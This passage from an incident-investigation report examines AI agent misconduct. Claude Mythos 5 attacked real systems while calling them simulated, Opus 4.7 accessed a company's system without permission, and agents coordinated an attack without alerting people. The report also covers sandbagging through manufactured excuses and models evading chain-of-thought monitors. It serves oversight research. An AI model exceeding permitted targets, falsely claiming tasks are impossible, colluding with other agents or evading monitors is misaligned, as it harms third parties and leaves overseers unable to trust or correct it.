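In July, Anthropic said its models had mistaken the real internet for a simulation, an explanation that seemed to fit the whole transcript of the worst incident. In its reasoning, Claude Mythos 5 treated 72% of the tool outputs as part of a simulation and did not address whether another 27% were simulated. It clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. Anthropic withdrew the explanation in September, largely because of experiments that went beyond reading transcripts.

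One of these was the test in which fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool output on its own and judged 79% of the outputs to be real. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. But the original took a position on almost three-quarters of the outputs, and it was nearly always the same position. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but something about the long run had changed how the model interpreted it.

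That experiment doesn't show whether the belief caused the attack. To test this, Anthropic resampled the transcripts, which works as follows:

1. Choose a point shortly before an important decision and discard everything after it.
2. Change one thing that the model has just read, for example by adding certificate details that make a server look real.
3. Let the model continue from there many times. For continuations of several turns, another Claude model supplies imitation tool outputs.
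4. Have a language model record whether each continuation includes the harmful action, and compare the results with continuations of the unedited transcript.

If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the target was fake, making the target look real should have reduced the attacks. The table gives results for all three models from the July disclosure.

| Model | Edit | Behaviour measured | Without edit | With edit |
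|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the server was real | Said the target might be real | 11% | 88% |
| Mythos 5 | The same signs | Acted outside its test environment | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the permitted targets, just before its next step | Stopped | 0% | 90% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company was years old | Accessed the company's system | 69% | 67% |
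| Opus 4.7 | Notice forbidding access | Accessed the company's system | 69% | 23% |
| Research model | Details changed to make the company look fake | Backed off within ten actions | 5.5% | 0% |
| Research model | Sentence in its reasoning saying the company was real | Backed off within ten actions | 5.5% | 100% |

The signs of reality changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did, so its stated belief can't fully explain its actions. The belief still had some influence. When a tool output included an explicit statement that the server was on the public internet, the model never uploaded its package by the original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so.

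The reminder about permitted targets suggests another cause. It stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started. The company concludes that Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but it found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

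Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already recognised that the company was real, so further proof made no difference, but it assumed it had permission to attack. A notice forbidding access removed most of that behaviour, and the rest was mainly reading.

A transcript records only one of the many things an agent might have done, and that one may be unusual. In the research model's transcript, the model stopped after recognising a real company. When staff replayed the run from the same point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. Someone who had read only the original transcript would reasonably have expected it to stop again.

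Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this peaked at about 88% soon after the model decided to upload the package, and was close to zero by the time it published the package. When the model admitted a small risk and staff asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the question described the answer as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, and 13% of the time otherwise. Interviewing a model after an incident is therefore useful, but the answers depend on how and when the interviewer asks.

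Interpretability research tries to infer what a model is representing from its activations, the numbers inside it. Anthropic used one tool that describes activations in a paragraph of English and another that measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually precede a given word. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of those (19%), the first tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. The second tool detected activity linked to words of doubt, such as "perhaps", slightly more often when the model was calling its surroundings simulated (11.6% of text positions, compared with 8.2% in similar passages).

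This is weak evidence of unstated doubt, because the first tool can invent things. The tool also described some of the model's answers as attempts to justify carrying on, but the model was writing a justification, so the tool may only have paraphrased the text. Anthropic treats the interpretability results as inconclusive on their own. Resampling gives stronger support for the new explanation, because it compares the model's behaviour under different conditions.

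Some of the evidence was visible to an ordinary reader of the transcript. In five places, Mythos 5 remarked that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. Early in the run it wrote that PyPI's bot protection looked like the real internet, and that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be acceptable. One action later it had decided that it was probably in a simulation. A sceptical reader might have doubted the July explanation from these passages alone. Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

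Resampling also has limits. The edits are artificial, and each continuation starts from a transcript that already contains misconduct, which may encourage more. The method requires access to the model, and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack lacked access to the main model involved. It would also cost too much for most transcripts. A reviewer can still treat an agent's explanation as a hypothesis, check it against what the agent did, and save resampling for cases where it matters whether the explanation is true.

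### Failures that look like honest ones

An agent can avoid a task by claiming that the task is impossible, and sometimes such a claim is true. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the intended way, so a reviewer who sees an agent give up on one has no reason to be suspicious.

The chain of thought can reveal biased reasoning that the actions and final answer don't show. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for mild forms of such reasoning, in which the model recognised a constraint and argued its way around it. An automated classifier flagged about 2% to 3% of training episodes, and 18.6% of those involved what the company calls a manufactured excuse to give up. In one, the model called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible anyway. A reviewer who saw only the actions and the final answer would have read an ordinary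 report that the task was impossible.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors detect more misbehaviour when they can read the chain of thought than when they see only actions. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. A developer can therefore replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model has similar ability and is easier to monitor, but uses more compute. Asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the model's reasoning about them also helped.

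Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts. They consider the chain of thought the most informative signal currently available. Watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight when harmful actions are obviously incriminating, but deliberate underperformance usually isn't incriminating, since it may be a plausible mistake or a decision to stop early.

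This signal's value depends on whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually led to the action. One test is to change the task, such as by adding a hint, and see whether the answer changes and whether the chain of thought reveals why. On its broader set of tests, *Monitoring Monitorability* found the leading models generally but not perfectly monitorable. The chain of thought is therefore worth reading, but an innocent-looking one doesn't prove that an agent tried its best.

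The chain of thought may also be becoming less useful to reviewers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI laboratories and other organisations, warned that monitorability might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Training can damage it directly. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about reward hacking led them to hide the behaviour. However, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that supervising a model's reasoning steps might improve safety even if it makes the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

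OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, performed better than its predecessors but was also better at avoiding monitoring, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Results from earlier models therefore don't reliably show how much a reviewer will learn from a new model's reasoning, and evaluators need to repeat the tests for each release. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using such measurements to decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs.

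Taylor says in a personal comment on the report that behaviour is usually much harder to catch when the model itself is unaware of it, and gives UK AISI's most difficult sandbagging test models as an example. If a model doesn't represent its underperformance as a choice, reviewers won't find it mentioned in even a perfectly honest chain of thought. Tools that examine activations might eventually help, but Taylor and colleagues don't consider them mature enough to make up for losing the chain of thought.

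A team can still look for underperformance in the pattern of results. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 50 ordinary programming tasks but only 25 of 50 tasks on a sensitive subject, and people and other models find the two sets equally hard. The gap is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18, so it's probably real even if each of the 25 failures looks like a genuine mistake. The gap doesn't prove that the agent held back, because its training may have covered the sensitive subject less well. The team could then rerun the tasks with different instructions, for example by removing any suggestion that a high score will lead to restrictions on the model. If the gap closes, a lack of ability probably didn't cause it. But neither check would catch an agent that underperforms equally on everything, whatever the instructions.

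A reviewer can also miss harm because it happens outside the transcript. Anthropic thinks this may be why its offline monitor flagged nothing in the research model's run once the reasoning was removed. The model's commands were harmful because the computers belonged to strangers, and a reviewer could establish that only by checking who owned the addresses.

### Failures spread over many runs

Someone carefully reading single transcripts from the Hugging Face attack would have noticed that something was wrong, since the agents wrote about it openly, but would have had much more trouble understanding how the whole attack worked.

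One agent, for example, acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly chosen runs had received work that originated with this coordinator. A reader of any one of those nine would have seen an agent receive a short coded request and carry out a small job, with no sign of how many others were working on the same plan.

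Some contributions would have looked like accidents. One agent, urged by another, tried an experiment that risked crashing its own container, and its transcript ends right afterwards. Read alone, the run looks like a technical failure, but messages on the board show that other agents were waiting for the result and, when the agent didn't return, warned everyone not to repeat the test.

A reader couldn't count on the agents to report one another either. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so.

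To reconstruct what had happened, Wijk and colleagues traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. An agent on the board could post under any name, and one accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action, after which some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. Because names were unreliable, the investigators looked for the command that had posted each message. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so to work out the order of events, the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had checked the clock. They tested this method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.

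Linking the records corrected misunderstandings that more reading of the same transcripts might have left in place. At first the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, with a nearly complete set of transcripts, they learned it was the name of an agent, usually the coordinator. Before that visit they had also been very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was.

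Their earlier set of about 285 transcripts had contained only around 30% of the relevant activity, and missing transcripts are especially damaging when events involve several agents. If a collection contains a random share *c* of all transcripts, the chance that it includes both sides of an exchange between two agents is about *c*², and for a chain of *k* agents it is about *c*^*k*:

| Share of transcripts | Both sides of an exchange | A complete chain of five agents |
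|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% |
| 30% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.001% |

The earlier set wasn't random, so the middle row is only a rough guide to what it contained. The bottom row shows a serious problem for any team that reads a random tenth of its transcripts, because the sample may well include an agent from a group effort but will almost never include the whole group. A team can get around this by treating each suspicious message as a lead and retrieving the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read it, even if they weren't in the sample.

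That works only if the agents communicated. Suppose ten copies of the invoice archive exist, and ten agents working separately each need disk space. Their instructions allow them to delete a copy as long as others remain. Each agent checks, sees other copies and deletes one. If they all check before any deletes, every agent has followed its instructions and the archive is gone. A reviewer could read all ten transcripts and approve every run. To find the failure, someone has to group the records by what the agents changed instead of by run, so that the ten deletions appear side by side. A program can do this for files, accounts or permissions, but a person has to decide which groupings are worth checking.

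The other records may also belong to someone else. Inside the real company's system, Claude Opus 4.7 found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. If those agents came from another developer, Anthropic could have read every transcript it owned without learning what they had done. The company under attack might have had the fullest record, because its logs would cover all access to its system.

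Linking is possible now largely because agents store their notes and write to one another in text. Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems may keep memories in formats that people can't read, or continue learning between sessions by changing the model itself. Investigators might then be able to establish that one agent had influenced another, but not to read what passed between them.
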